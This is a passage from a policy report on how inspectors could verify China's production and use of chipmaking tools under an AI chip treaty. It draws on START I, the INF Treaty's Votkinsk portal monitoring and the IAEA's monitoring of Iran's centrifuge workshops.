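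The inspectorate then compares the record with the fab's declaration. If the fab declared 5,250 passes, the difference is 30, or 0.6 percent. The difference may have an innocent cause, such as the two sides counting test wafers differently, so they would have to agree on a tolerance. Even a small tolerance could hide many chips. For 20 scanners at the middle rate, 1 percent of a year's passes is about 386,000, which is enough for 10,700 wafers of AI processors. With 65 chips per wafer and a 40 percent yield, that makes about 280,000 good chips.

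Inspectors should therefore look at the running total as well as each day's result. Random daily errors of 1 percent mostly cancel out over a year, leaving an error of about 0.05 percent in the total, but a steady shortfall does not cancel out.

### Authentication and certification

The inspectorate needs authentication, which is confidence that the device is genuine and that nobody has altered it or its data. The host needs certification, which is confidence that the device collects only what the parties agreed and cannot damage or stop the tool. These needs conflict because the host cannot be confident about what is in a device it has never opened, but letting the host examine the device gives it an opportunity to tamper.

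Arms-control inspectors have long had to manage this conflict. Baker describes a typical procedure from START I, the 1991 treaty that limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. The side under inspection provided some of the inspectors' equipment and checked the rest, and the inspectors could then test all of it against known standards for signs of sabotage. Inspectors could test a pulse counter in a similar way, by watching the scanner print a known number of wafers and checking the counter's reading against that number.

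Joint design would help because neither side would have to accept a sealed box from the other. But the factory that makes the devices might not follow the design, so the parties could order more devices than they need and dismantle a random selection. The host would take some apart to look for hidden transmitters. Inspectors would take others apart after the devices had spent time in the host's hands. Suppose that the factory delivers 40 devices, four of which someone has altered, and the host dismantles 20 at random. The chance that all four escape is:

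(20/40) × (19/39) × (18/38) × (17/37) = 0.053, or about 5 percent

A single altered device would have a 50 percent chance of escaping. The method also relies on examiners recognising alterations, which is difficult inside a modern chip.

Publishing the device's code would let outside experts look for flaws, but it wouldn't prove that the device runs that code. For AI chips, Baker and colleagues list a related unsolved problem, how to check that a scan of a chip's physical layout matches its published design. A device that only counts could use much simpler electronics, which both sides could examine more easily.

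The parties could also limit what the device reports. Pulses per pass give clues about a chipmaker's process, and hourly counts show how fast a scanner works and how often it breaks down. To protect these details, the device could report only a monthly total for the whole fab, or only whether output had stayed below a limit.

Each reduction would also remove data that inspectors could use for cross-checks. One possible compromise is to keep the detailed records in a sealed store at the fab and give the inspectorate the totals and a digital fingerprint of those records. In a dispute, both sides could open the store and use the fingerprint to check that nobody had changed the records.

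### Missile telemetry and nuclear monitors

START I is the closest precedent for sharing a machine's operating data. A missile on a test flight radios measurements of its performance to the ground. Scher and colleagues report that the two countries shared almost all of this data, along with any playback equipment and formatting details needed to interpret it. According to Baker, the treaty also barred both sides from hiding the data by encrypting broadcasts, jamming foreign receivers, transmitting in a narrow beam or putting the data in a capsule that fell to the ground, except for 11 permitted uses of encryption or capsules a year.

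The data helped each country check how many warheads a new type of missile could carry. It covered only test flights and did not show how many missiles a factory had built. Under New START, the treaty that followed in 2011, the two sides exchanged data on at most five launches a year.

The exchange was credible partly because each country could record the other's broadcasts with its own antennas and compare them with the recordings it received. A scanner sends out no signal that a foreign station could pick up, so inspectors of chipmaking tools would have no independent copy of the data and would depend much more on the device.

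The IAEA has more experience with equipment that stays in place. It has over 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors and more than 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. Some of the seals are electronic: they send light through a loop of optical fibre and record the time if anyone opens the loop. A seal can show that nobody has reached the material since the last count, but it doesn't measure the material. On a chipmaking tool, a seal could show that a monitoring device had stayed attached or a retired scanner had stayed unplugged.

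In Iran, the IAEA also measured what a plant was producing, using an online enrichment monitor installed at Natanz in early 2016 under the 2015 nuclear deal. The monitor measured gamma radiation from uranium gas in a pipe, along with the gas's pressure and temperature, and calculated the share of uranium-235, the isotope that matters for both fuel and weapons. Inspectors could follow the enrichment level without taking a sample each time. The monitor did not count centrifuges, which the IAEA tracked by other means, including cameras at centrifuge workshops. It also could not detect enrichment at a plant without a monitor.

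Iran stopped applying the deal's extra monitoring in February 2021, and the IAEA lost access to the monitor's data. In June 2022 Iran had the equipment removed. The device worked only while the host consented. A host that withdraws consent does at least warn other states, which it would not do by cheating secretly.

### China's likely objection

China has already objected to foreign monitoring hardware in chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip the company had designed for Chinese buyers. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and location functions in exported chips, and asked Nvidia to explain the risks and provide supporting documents. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

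The concern is reasonable even if this particular accusation was wrong. ASML can reportedly disable its EUV scanners remotely, and the MIRI draft lists remote deactivation as a possible method for verifying how states use AI chips. A device that could stop a scanner would give foreign governments power over Chinese industry. Even a device that only counted would show which fabs were busiest and which tools kept failing. That information could help American officials write better export controls and help military planners choose targets.

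The objection is weaker against a device that China had helped to design. The H20 was a finished product from a company subject to American law. A treaty device could be built with no means of receiving commands, and inspectors could fit the same model in American fabs, though American chipmakers would then probably make similar complaints about Chinese inspectors. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification methods that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. For chipmaking tools, it would be simpler to use monitoring devices that cannot switch the tools off.

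China might still refuse. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, so rival states can accept serious intrusions when they want an agreement. But a government can use fear of spying as an excuse to avoid inspection, and inspectors can't tell from a refusal alone whether the fear is genuine.

### Retrofitting, false signals and maturity

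Most of China's immersion scanners are already in fabs, so inspectors would have to add devices to working machines. Baker and colleagues see being able to add external devices to existing hardware as an advantage in data centres, because operators could keep their chips. They also warn that cheats could probably get round such devices until research advances. Fitting a sensor near a scanner's laser would probably require the toolmaker's drawings and engineers. A service ban could rule out that help for ASML's scanners, and for domestic scanners the inspectors would need help from a company under the authority of the state they were checking.

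There are few enough scanners to put sensors on all of them. Chinese chipmakers have reportedly bought 343 from ASML, and Aishengna plans to build 25 by the end of 2027, for a total of 368. Three sensors on each would make about 1,100, and the IAEA uses roughly 1,800 cameras and sensors worldwide. If there were 20 process tools for each scanner (an illustrative ratio), inspectors would have another 7,400 machines to cover. They could put power meters on most of these and choose a few at random for closer checks.

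A state could defeat a monitoring device in two ways. It could interfere with the sensor to make the reading too low. Using several sensors that measure different things makes this harder, because all the false readings have to agree. It could also pass off forbidden work as permitted work without touching the sensor, since a pulse counter records the same thing whichever chip the scanner prints.

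Honest fabs will also produce odd readings, for example during repairs and test runs. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy when data centres cooperate, but that nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate evasion. If a similar test wrongly flagged 5 percent of honestly used scanners each day, a fleet of 300 would produce 15 false alarms a day.

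Ansari argues that a device needs to reveal tampering rather than withstand every attack, which is also the IAEA's standard. The paper rates each mechanism on a four-step scale: "currently deployable" (working prototypes or products exist), "near-term" (engineers could build it without basic research), "requires R&D" (it is plausible but has no working prototype) and "speculative" (it is only a concept). The table applies this scale to chipmaking tools. Ansari assessed mechanisms for AI computers, so the table's ratings are judgements by analogy.

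| Option | Retrofitting | Main weakness | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter | Easy | Shows activity but not the product | Currently deployable |
| Electronic seal | Easy | Shows a breach but not what happened afterwards | Currently deployable |
| Wafer counter | Fairly easy | Does not identify the chips | Near-term |
| Laser pulse counter | Needs the toolmaker's help | Could disturb the scanner | Near-term |
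| Signed data from the tool's own interface | Easy if the tool follows SEMI standards | The toolmaker controls the source | Near-term, but weak against a state |
| Jointly certified device that reports only totals | Depends on the sensors | Both sides must trust its electronics | Requires R&D |

### Tools without a device

Monitoring devices are easiest to interpret when a tool is supposed to be switched off. A sealed scanner should fire no pulses, so inspectors don't need to set a tolerance or understand the fab's process. Scher and colleagues apply this principle to AI chips. They would require a state to power off its chips if the available methods can't provide enough assurance about how it is using them, and inspectors would have to continually verify that the chips stay off. The same rule could apply to surplus scanners.

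A device can report only on a tool that the state has declared and inspectors have fitted. In the earlier example, the state had 326 scanners and declared 322. All 322 devices could send accurate records while the other four scanners made chips. The inspectorate might become more confident in the false declaration, because everything it could check would be correct. A surplus of etching might expose the hidden scanners if they shared etchers with declared ones, but not if they were on a separate line with its own process tools.

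The treaty could require inspectors to fit a device to every new scanner before it left the toolmaker's plant, so that the device could record the scanner's location and use from the start. Inspectors would still need to know about every plant that built scanners and be sure that no scanner left without a device.

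## How have inspectors watched factories that make controlled machines?

Inspectors have continuously monitored factories, but never one that makes chipmaking tools. From 2016 to 2021, the IAEA tracked the parts of Iran's uranium centrifuges from the workshops that made them to the plants that used them. From 1988 to 2009, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Soviet Union and later Russia, and checked what left it. In both cases, as would be true of Chinese scanners, the state under inspection controlled the factory, and no foreign vendor kept records that could confirm the count.

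### Why inspectors counted centrifuge parts

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas in a tall, narrow cylinder called a rotor. The heavier isotope, uranium-238, drifts towards the wall, which leaves slightly more uranium-235 near the centre. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant connects many of them in a cascade.

In many designs, the rotor consists of several thin-walled tubes joined by bellows, short flexible rings that let a long rotor bend slightly as it speeds up. Iran's basic model, the IR-1, has aluminium tubes and bellows of maraging steel, a very strong alloy. Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* lists each tube as 40 centimetres long and the whole rotor assembly as 180 centimetres, so an IR-1 probably needs four tubes.

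The 2015 nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), contains special rules for centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows. The text doesn't give a reason, but it may be that these parts are much harder to make than the centrifuge's outer casing. A rotor spins so fast that a small flaw can destroy it, so its tubes need strong materials and very even walls. Only specialised equipment can make them. A flow-forming machine stretches a metal tube over a mandrel, a precisely shaped core, until the wall is thin enough. A filament-winding machine wraps carbon fibre around a mandrel.

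If inspectors counted only finished centrifuges, a state could stockpile tubes and assemble them later at a secret site. Counting the tubes closes that route, because they limit how many centrifuges the state can build:

maximum centrifuges = rotor tubes ÷ tubes per centrifuge

A state with 4,000 tubes (an illustrative figure) could build at most 1,000 centrifuges if each used four. The number of tubes per centrifuge differs between designs, so inspectors also need to know the design. The deal required the parties to agree, before it took effect, on a template for describing each type of centrifuge. A treaty on chipmaking tools would need similar definitions, such as one for immersion scanners.

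### The 20-year plan for Iran's workshops

Under the deal, Iran had to give the IAEA an inventory of all its rotor tubes and bellows, including those inside finished centrifuges, and report every change. Inspectors could count and number the parts, and use cameras and seals to keep track of them between visits.

Iran also had to declare every place it made these parts, along with its flow-forming machines, filament-winding machines and mandrels. The IAEA could monitor this equipment continuously to check that Iran used it only for centrifuges the deal allowed. The rules on rotor tubes and bellows were meant to last 20 years, five years longer than the cap on Iran's stock of enriched uranium.

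Other rules covered complete machines. Iran kept its spare centrifuges in storage under continuous monitoring and could take one out only to replace a failed or damaged one. Inspectors could visit the relevant buildings at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, every day if they asked. They could therefore check how many centrifuges Iran had made as well as how many it had installed. When a state's chipmaking tools are built domestically, outsiders cannot confirm how many have been made.

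Cameras in declared workshops would not reveal an undeclared one. If the IAEA suspected a site, it could ask for access, but the process could take 24 days: 14 for Iran and the IAEA to agree on terms, up to seven for a commission of the deal's parties to decide what Iran should do, and three for Iran to comply. Inspectors might still find traces of uranium after that long, but a workshop that had only made rotors would have none. Its owners could probably also remove a few machines and mandrels in that time.

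The monitoring was cheap. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) puts the annual cost of all the agency's work under the Iran nuclear deal and a related agreement, the Additional Protocol, at €10.4 million, which is not much more than a fab pays for one of its cheaper process tools.

### How the IAEA lost count

The IAEA began monitoring the deal on 16 January 2016. The United States withdrew in May 2018, and a year later Iran started dropping its commitments in stages. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying them altogether, and inspectors lost access to the centrifuge workshops five years into the 20-year plan.

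The IAEA's cameras stayed in place, so the count did not fail immediately. In September 2021 Iran agreed to let inspectors service the equipment and replace its storage media. The used media remained in Iran under joint seals (IAEA, 2021), so inspectors could not see the recordings. If Iran had later handed over a complete set, inspectors could have filled in the missing months.

Radio Farda's *آژانس*, a Persian-language news report from November 2021, relays a New York Times account that a small drone struck a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, that June. Iran blamed Israel and told the IAEA it was investigating whether the attackers had used the agency's cameras. The IAEA categorically denied that its cameras had played any part.

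In late September, inspectors serviced their equipment everywhere except Karaj, where Iran refused them entry. The Wall Street Journal reported in November that Karaj was making parts for advanced centrifuges again. A senior diplomat told Reuters that the IAEA could not say whether the workshop was running. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2021), in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, concluded that inspectors had become less able to detect Iran moving equipment to undeclared sites.

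In June 2022 Iran had all the monitoring equipment for the deal removed. The IAEA reports that it then lost continuity of knowledge about how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran had made and still had, and that it will not be able to restore that knowledge. No IAEA camera recorded what the workshops made after that date. Iran could still provide its own production records, but it would presumably have left out any rotors it had hidden.

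Inspectors could still count the centrifuges installed in Iran's enrichment plants until June 2025, because Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement, which covers nuclear material, gave them access. By then Iran had installed more than 20,000 centrifuges there, in 125 cascades. But inspectors did not know how many Iran had made, so they could not have told from the plant counts whether it had stored another 1,000 elsewhere.

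### The position in 2026

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, hitting workshops at Karaj and Isfahan and a research centre in Tehran that made advanced rotors. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety and assessed the damage from commercial satellite images. The images could show that a building had been destroyed, but not whether its machines and rotors were still inside when it was hit.

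In November 2025 the IAEA's board asked for regular information on Iran's stock of centrifuges and related equipment. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), published in June, the agency reported that it could not provide any information on how many centrifuges Iran had, or on whether Iran had stopped making, assembling and testing them. It attributed this to its lack of access to the workshops since February 2021, more than four years before the bombing.

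The day before the attacks began, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors also can't estimate how many centrifuges Iran could install there, because they don't have a count of its spares.

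Outside analysts can suggest where production might resume. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) names the Pickaxe Mountain tunnel complex as a possible site for making parts, assembling centrifuges and enriching uranium. The institute doesn't claim that any of this has started. The Iranian news site Tabnak reproduces the IAEA's November report in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), and stresses that the agency's inability to verify Iran's stocks doesn't prove that Iran has diverted anything. That is correct, but even if Iran has diverted nothing, it could not now prove it.

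The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026) reports that Iran told the IAEA that talks on restarting inspections could not resume while the American president was publicly threatening to attack its nuclear sites. Iran has reason to worry about how others might use information on its workshops, even though no public evidence shows that the cameras helped the attackers at Karaj. China might also worry about giving an inspectorate the addresses of its scanner plants.

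### Resident inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Votkinsk plant had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, and went on assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. Both travelled in closed canisters, so an observer outside the plant could not tell them apart by sight.

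The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to monitor each other's factory gates. Each could station up to 30 resident inspectors at one plant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter from the official history of American inspections. The United States chose Votkinsk, and the Soviet Union chose a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for banned American missiles.

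The first American team at Votkinsk arrived in July 1988 with 19 members, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. Soviet engineers began building the Americans' housing, offices and inspection buildings during the first year, and were still working on the dormitories in the spring of 1989. For the first six weeks, teams changed every 15 days. Contractors from the Hughes Technical Services Company began arriving in mid-August.

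Inspectors watched the plant's perimeter and gates but had no right to enter the factory. They could weigh and measure departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and could have a small number of missile canisters opened each year. This let them check the plant's output without seeing how it made the missiles. A toolmaker might tolerate similar inspections because they wouldn't reveal how it makes its tools.

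For the remaining missiles, the Americans wanted to see inside the canister without opening it. They planned to X-ray each railcar that carried a missile with a large machine called CargoScan and look for the second stage of an SS-20, which was presumably a good way to tell the two missiles apart.

### The 1990 dispute over CargoScan

CargoScan took almost two years to bring into use. Soviet engineers laid its foundation and built a rail spur and a wall to contain the radiation. The two governments settled the rules for its use only in December 1989, when they signed a memorandum on equipment and procedures at both plants. The X-ray source arrived in January 1990. The Los Angeles Times (1989) had already reported that complex instruments were causing delays, and that the United States had sometimes engaged in technological "overkill". Officials defended the equipment as possible preparation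 for a treaty on long-range missiles.

In March 1990 the two sides disagreed about whether CargoScan was ready, and the Soviets sent a missile out through the gate anyway. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* calls the episode a rare low point for the treaty. The American secretary of state, James Baker, complained to Moscow. Los Angeles Times (1990) described his protest as probably the highest-level complaint about the treaty so far. The newspaper explained that officials feared conservative critics would use the dispute against two larger arms agreements due for signature that year.

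Within weeks, the two sides agreed on technical and operational changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let CargoScan do what the memorandum allowed. The Soviets were presumably worried that an X-ray could reveal more about the SS-25 than the fact that it was not an SS-20. By the end of March, according to the Federation of American Scientists, inspectors were X-raying railcars as they left the plant.

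Both governments had reasons to compromise. They wanted further treaties, and they already had a joint commission in Geneva that dealt with problems from the two plants. Each also had inspectors at the other's factory, so if Moscow had barred inspectors from Votkinsk, it could have expected Washington to do the same at Magna.

### Cost and the end in 2009

The American agency in charge of INF inspections expected to spend $82.9 million in 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance*. That covered all its work, including visits to missile bases and escorts for Soviet inspectors, so Votkinsk accounted for only part of it. Even adjusted for inflation, the total is less than the price of the most expensive EUV scanner.

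The INF Treaty gave inspectors the right to watch the gates until 2001. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, kept American inspectors at Votkinsk for longer and gave them a task closer to keeping an account of chipmaking tools. A single SS-20 leaving the plant would have violated the INF Treaty, but START I allowed a limited number of mobile long-range missiles, so inspectors had to count the ones that came out.

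START I expired on 5 December 2009, and the inspectors left. Its replacement, New START, did not station inspectors permanently at factory gates. Instead, Russia had to notify the United States before new missiles left the plant, and each missile carried a unique identifier that inspectors could check later at its base. This was cheaper and less intrusive, but it relied more on Russia's own report of what it had built.

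### The duty to declare manufacture

Many more states have accepted a much lighter duty to report what their factories make. That duty comes from the Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its ordinary nuclear safeguards agreement. The standard text, IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), requires a state that adopts it to describe "the scale of operations" at every location where certain activities take place. IAEA's *List of activities referred to in Article 2.a.(iv) of the Protocol* (1998) begins with making centrifuge rotor tubes and assembling gas centrifuges, and also covers equipment for other ways of enriching uranium, such as laser-based systems.

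Inspectors learn from these declarations where the factories are and roughly how much they make, but not the exact number of items. The state does not have to list items by serial number or report when each one leaves the factory. Inspectors can ask to visit a declared factory if they have a question about the declaration or find an inconsistency in it, but they have no general right to stay and watch production.

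At a scanner plant, this could miss several machines a year. If a toolmaker described its scale as about 20 scanners a year but built 24, few people would call the description false. The four extra scanners would be as many as the state hid in the earlier example.

The duty is lighter still for nuclear-weapon states. Under the text the UK government (2024) published, Britain has to describe such factories only where their work is linked to fuel-cycle operations in a state without nuclear weapons. If the United States and China negotiated a similar exemption for chipmaking tools, they might not have to describe many of the most important plants.

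A basic declaration would still be useful and easy to arrange. According to U.S. government instructions, a standard form for reporting under the Additional Protocol covers "manufacturing, assembly or construction activities" related to nuclear work. A similar form would require Shanghai Aishengna to give an inspectorate its factory's address and approximate output, so the inspectorate would at least know which site to watch.

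### How scanners compare with rotors and missiles

Some of the conditions that helped inspectors in Iran and at Votkinsk also apply to scanners.

| | Centrifuge rotors in Iran | Missiles at Votkinsk | Immersion scanners in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| How inspectors know the plant | Iran's declaration | The treaty | No declaration, though journalists have identified a manufacturer |
| What they can recognise | Numbered tubes and bellows | A missile stage of known size | A large machine, but one that can leave in parts |
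| What is hard to replace | The rotor and the equipment that makes it | The missile's stages | Precision optics and some Japanese components |
| Who or what keeps watch | Cameras, seals and visiting inspectors | Up to 30 resident inspectors | Nobody |
| How long it lasted | 5 of 20 planned years | 21 years | Not applicable |

The comparison with missiles is weakest at the factory gate. A missile left Votkinsk on a railcar, in a canister whose size inspectors knew. A scanner can leave its factory in many crates, some of which may look like deliveries of spare parts. Inspectors would have to decide which part to count as the scanner. The projection lens is a good candidate because a scanner needs only one and the lens's quality is hard to match. It could play the same role in monitoring as a centrifuge's rotor tube, provided that inspectors also knew about spare lenses.

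A hidden scanner plant would probably be easier to find than a hidden workshop for centrifuge rotors. Centrifuge parts are small, and a few machines can make them in an ordinary building. Scanner production needs a clean, stable building, many specialist suppliers and a fab willing to test the machines. But the Shenzhen team kept its EUV prototype out of public view for months, so inspectors would be unable to assume they knew every site.

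A camera can watch a machine day and night for little money, but after February 2021 the IAEA could not see what its cameras in Iran recorded. Resident inspectors at a factory gate, by contrast, can report a problem the same day, as the Americans did at Votkinsk when a missile left without an X-ray. A scanner plant that ships only 20 machines a year would not need 30 inspectors.

Neither method works without the host's consent. Votkinsk probably lasted longer because both countries were under inspection for much of the time and wanted further treaties. Iran accepted inspections as part of a bargain that mainly gave it relief from sanctions, and it lost much of that relief when the United States withdrew. China would have more reason to keep foreign inspectors at its plants if it had its own inspectors at toolmakers in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States.

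The possible error grows for as long as inspectors are absent:

maximum unrecorded machines = highest production rate × time without observation

At the production rate planned for 2027, 20 immersion scanners could go uncounted in each year without observation. If the inspectorate sent copies of its records abroad every day, this gap would start only on the day the host cut inspectors off. Otherwise the inspectorate could also lose earlier records, as the IAEA did when it lost the right to see recordings that were still in Iran.

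## What would inspection of a toolmaker's plant involve?

Inspectors would record each new machine inside the plant that built it, watch it leave and check that it reached a declared fab. For every plant the inspectors knew about, their records would replace those that a foreign vendor keeps of the machines it builds. No published proposal sets out the procedure in detail. For plants upstream of the fabs, Baker lists only reports on chipmaking machines, monitoring of purchases, and perhaps cameras and exit monitoring at suppliers that dominate their market. Nuclear inspection methods could supply the missing details, although applying them to scanners is an inference.

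### Following one scanner from plant to fab

The state would first declare every plant that assembles scanners, along with the suppliers of the few parts that are hardest to make, and it should do so early. States with comprehensive IAEA safeguards must submit preliminary design information on a new nuclear facility as soon as they decide to build it, as the IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019) explains. Under a similar rule for scanner plants, inspectors would learn about a plant well before it finished its first machine.

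Inspectors would then walk through the building with its drawings, looking for undeclared rooms and exits. Some spaces are hard to enter, and for these the IAEA suggests access panels with sensors that report when someone opens them. At a scanner plant, inspectors would also count the assembly bays, the clean, stable spaces where workers put the machines together, because the number of bays limits output:

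maximum scanners per year = assembly bays × 12 ÷ months to assemble one scanner

If a plant has ten bays and each scanner occupies one for six months (illustrative figures), the plant can finish at most 20 scanners a year. If the owner declared ten bays and inspectors found 15, the inspectors would have good reason to ask what the other five were for.

At final assembly, each scanner would get a serial number and a tag that breaks if anyone removes it. Baker's imagined agreement requires states to report unique identifiers for their chipmaking machines, and Wasil and colleagues cite the IAEA's numbered, tamper-evident seals as a precedent. The tag should go on the main frame, which normally stays with the scanner for life. Inspectors would also record the serial numbers of the lens, light source and wafer stages, since the owner may replace these later. They could fit any monitoring device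 at the same time.

Inspectors could do all this without living at the plant. At some enrichment plants, the operator reports each change in its inventory to a "mailbox", an electronic record that it cannot alter afterwards. The operator makes the entry as soon as possible, for example within a day of filling a cylinder of uranium, and then keeps the cylinder in an agreed place for a set time in case inspectors want to check it. A toolmaker could make an entry when it starts to assemble a scanner and another when it finishes, and then hold the scanner for a week. Because inspectors would arrive without warning, the toolmaker would have to declare each scanner before it knew whether anyone would check. Any scanner on the factory floor without an entry would be a violation.

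Cameras would monitor the loading doors between inspectors' visits. Inspectors would need to examine only crates large enough to hold a controlled part, and would seal those containing a declared scanner. Baker would allow AI chips to travel only between declared places, for a limited time and under video surveillance. If the same rule applied to scanners, inspectors would learn of a missing crate within days.

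At the fab, inspectors would check the seals, match the serial numbers, confirm that the scanner had been installed, and add its location to the tool account. Scher and Thiergart describe the same basic approach for AI chips, in which inspectors first establish where the chips are and then make sure they remain monitored.

### Checking a sample of tools

A scanner could still disappear after installation, so inspectors would have to return to the fabs. They could save time by checking a random sample. Suppose that 400 tools have left a plant and 20 of them, or 5 percent, are missing from their declared fabs. If inspectors pick 50 serial numbers at random and ask to see those machines, the chance that they find at least one gap is:

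1 − 0.95^50 = 0.92, or about 92 percent

The formula treats each pick as independent, but inspectors would not check the same machine twice, so the true figure is slightly higher, at about 94 percent.

The method works much less well when few machines are missing. If four are missing instead of 20, the formula gives only a 39 percent chance of detection. Inspectors would have to check about 175 of the 400 machines to raise that to 90 percent. They could also repeat the exercise, since a machine in a secret fab will probably stay there. Four separate samples of 50 over a year would raise the chance to about 87 percent.

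The inspectors must choose which numbers to check themselves and see the machines soon afterwards, or the host could move one machine between fabs to stand in for another. They should also visit several fabs at the same time, in case the host has put the same tag on two machines. A machine may be missing for an innocent reason, such as a repair elsewhere, but the host should have reported the move before the inspectors asked.

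Sampling tests only whether the machines on the list are where the state says they are. It cannot reveal a tool from an undeclared plant, or one that a declared plant built and shipped without recording it, because neither has a serial number on the list for inspectors to pick.

### Why scanners are easier to follow than process tools

China's planned output of immersion scanners is small enough for inspectors to check every one. Aishengna aims to build about 20 in 2027. Few Chinese companies make scanners, whereas Naura, AMEC, SiCarrier and others make many types of process tool. A scanner is also larger than most process tools and takes longer to assemble, so inspectors are more likely to notice one that is not on the list.

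The effect of assembly time can be large. Suppose that inspectors make six unannounced visits a year at random times, and that an undeclared scanner stands in its bay for six months (an illustrative figure). Each visit has a 50 percent chance of falling within those months, so the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.5^6 = 0.98, or 98 percent

For an etching machine that takes three weeks to assemble (also illustrative), the chance is only about 30 percent. A toolmaker that hid many etching machines would run a greater risk, but inspectors would have to spot the undeclared ones among dozens of legitimate machines. Both figures assume the hidden machine is somewhere inspectors are allowed to look.

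Sampling is also less useful for process tools. If China had 7,400 of them, the illustrative figure used earlier, a sample of 50 would have a 92 percent chance of exposing a 5 percent gap. But that gap would be 370 machines, enough to support about 18 scanners. A state could hide the process tools for a substantial secret line and have a fair chance of passing.

Deciding what to count is difficult. Many etching and deposition tools consist of several chambers around a shared unit that moves the wafers. Adding two chambers to a tool with four raises its capacity by up to half without changing the number of machines, so inspectors would do better to count chambers rather than machines. Some toolmakers also sell similar deposition equipment to makers of solar cells and displays, so a process tool that leaves a plant may not be used to make chips.

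An inspectorate could deal with this by monitoring riskier tools more closely. Wasil and colleagues describe how the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons already does something similar, sorting chemicals into three schedules and varying the intensity of its inspections with the threat. A chip treaty could require serial numbers and arrival checks for scanners and a few types of advanced etching and deposition tools, and only annual production figures for the rest.

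### Which parts to count

Centrifuge inspectors counted rotor tubes because nobody could build a centrifuge without them. A scanner has three main candidates for the same role.

The projection lens is the best component for inspectors to count. It is a tall stack of very precise glass elements that shrinks the circuit pattern and focuses it on the wafer. A scanner needs only one, which should last for many years. A lens made for immersion lithography has almost no other use, so a supplier would struggle to explain why it had built more lenses than its customers had scanners.

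The light source is a weaker choice. Eye surgeons use lasers with the same 193-nanometre wavelength as a DUV scanner, although theirs are far less powerful. Fabs also replace the laser's main modules regularly, so a large order could be for repairs. Counting only complete lasers would miss modules that someone could assemble into another laser.

Wafer stages must move fast and stop within a few nanometres of the right place. Measurement tools also need precise stages, and stages are made from motors and position sensors that have many industrial uses. Inspectors could count finished stages of a declared design, but they would struggle to track the motors and sensors.

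The best-known Chinese developers of these components are the optics institute in Changchun that worked on the Shenzhen EUV prototype, RSLaser for light sources, and U-Precision for stages. Aishengna has not published a supplier list, and some of its critical parts reportedly come from Japan. The state would therefore have to declare the suppliers, and inspectors would need access to the lens plant as well as the scanner plant.

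Counting all three parts is more informative than counting one, because a complete scanner needs all three. The table gives an example account for a year in which a state starts with no spare parts and declares 20 new scanners. Each scanner's set of stages counts as one unit.

| Part | Made or imported | In declared scanners | Spares that inspectors found | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection lens | 24 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
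| Light source | 45 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Set of wafer stages | 30 | 20 | 5 | 5 |

The unexplained parts could make at most two more scanners, because only two lenses are missing. If inspectors had counted only light sources, they would have had to allow for ten. This limit of two holds only if inspectors know every lens maker. It also doesn't cover scanners with a different kind of lens, so the treaty would have to add new designs as they appeared.

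### Machines that don't fit the procedure

A toolmaker may never have the complete scanner in one place before delivery. ASML has sometimes skipped some factory tests and done them at the customer's fab to deliver sooner. A Chinese company could go further and send the lens, stages and laser directly from their suppliers to the fab. Inspectors at the toolmaker's gate would then see only some of the parts. The simplest solution is to start the record when the lens leaves the lens plant and assign the scanner's serial number when workers fit the lens to a frame, wherever that happens.

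A prototype may never leave the building. A count based on shipments would miss the Shenzhen EUV machine even if it began making chips. The treaty could count a machine once it can print a pattern on a wafer. That would include research machines, and the host would probably demand stricter limits on access to them. Inspectors might settle for confirming that the machine was still there and counting the wafers that entered the room.

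Refurbished scanners could be counted twice or not at all. A company might replace the worn parts in an old ASML machine and sell it as new. It might also build one working scanner from three broken ones, which should remove three machines from the account and add one. Inspectors could require the rebuilt machine to keep the serial number of its frame and ask to see what remained of the other two. An old scanner that arrived at the workshop without a number would need an explanation, though it might just have been missed in the opening count.

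Upgrades change what scanners can do without changing how many there are. New software, a better alignment sensor or a faster stage could make a scanner built for 28 nm chips suitable for 7 nm ones. The account should therefore record each scanner's type as well as its number, and the owner should report any upgrade that changes its type.

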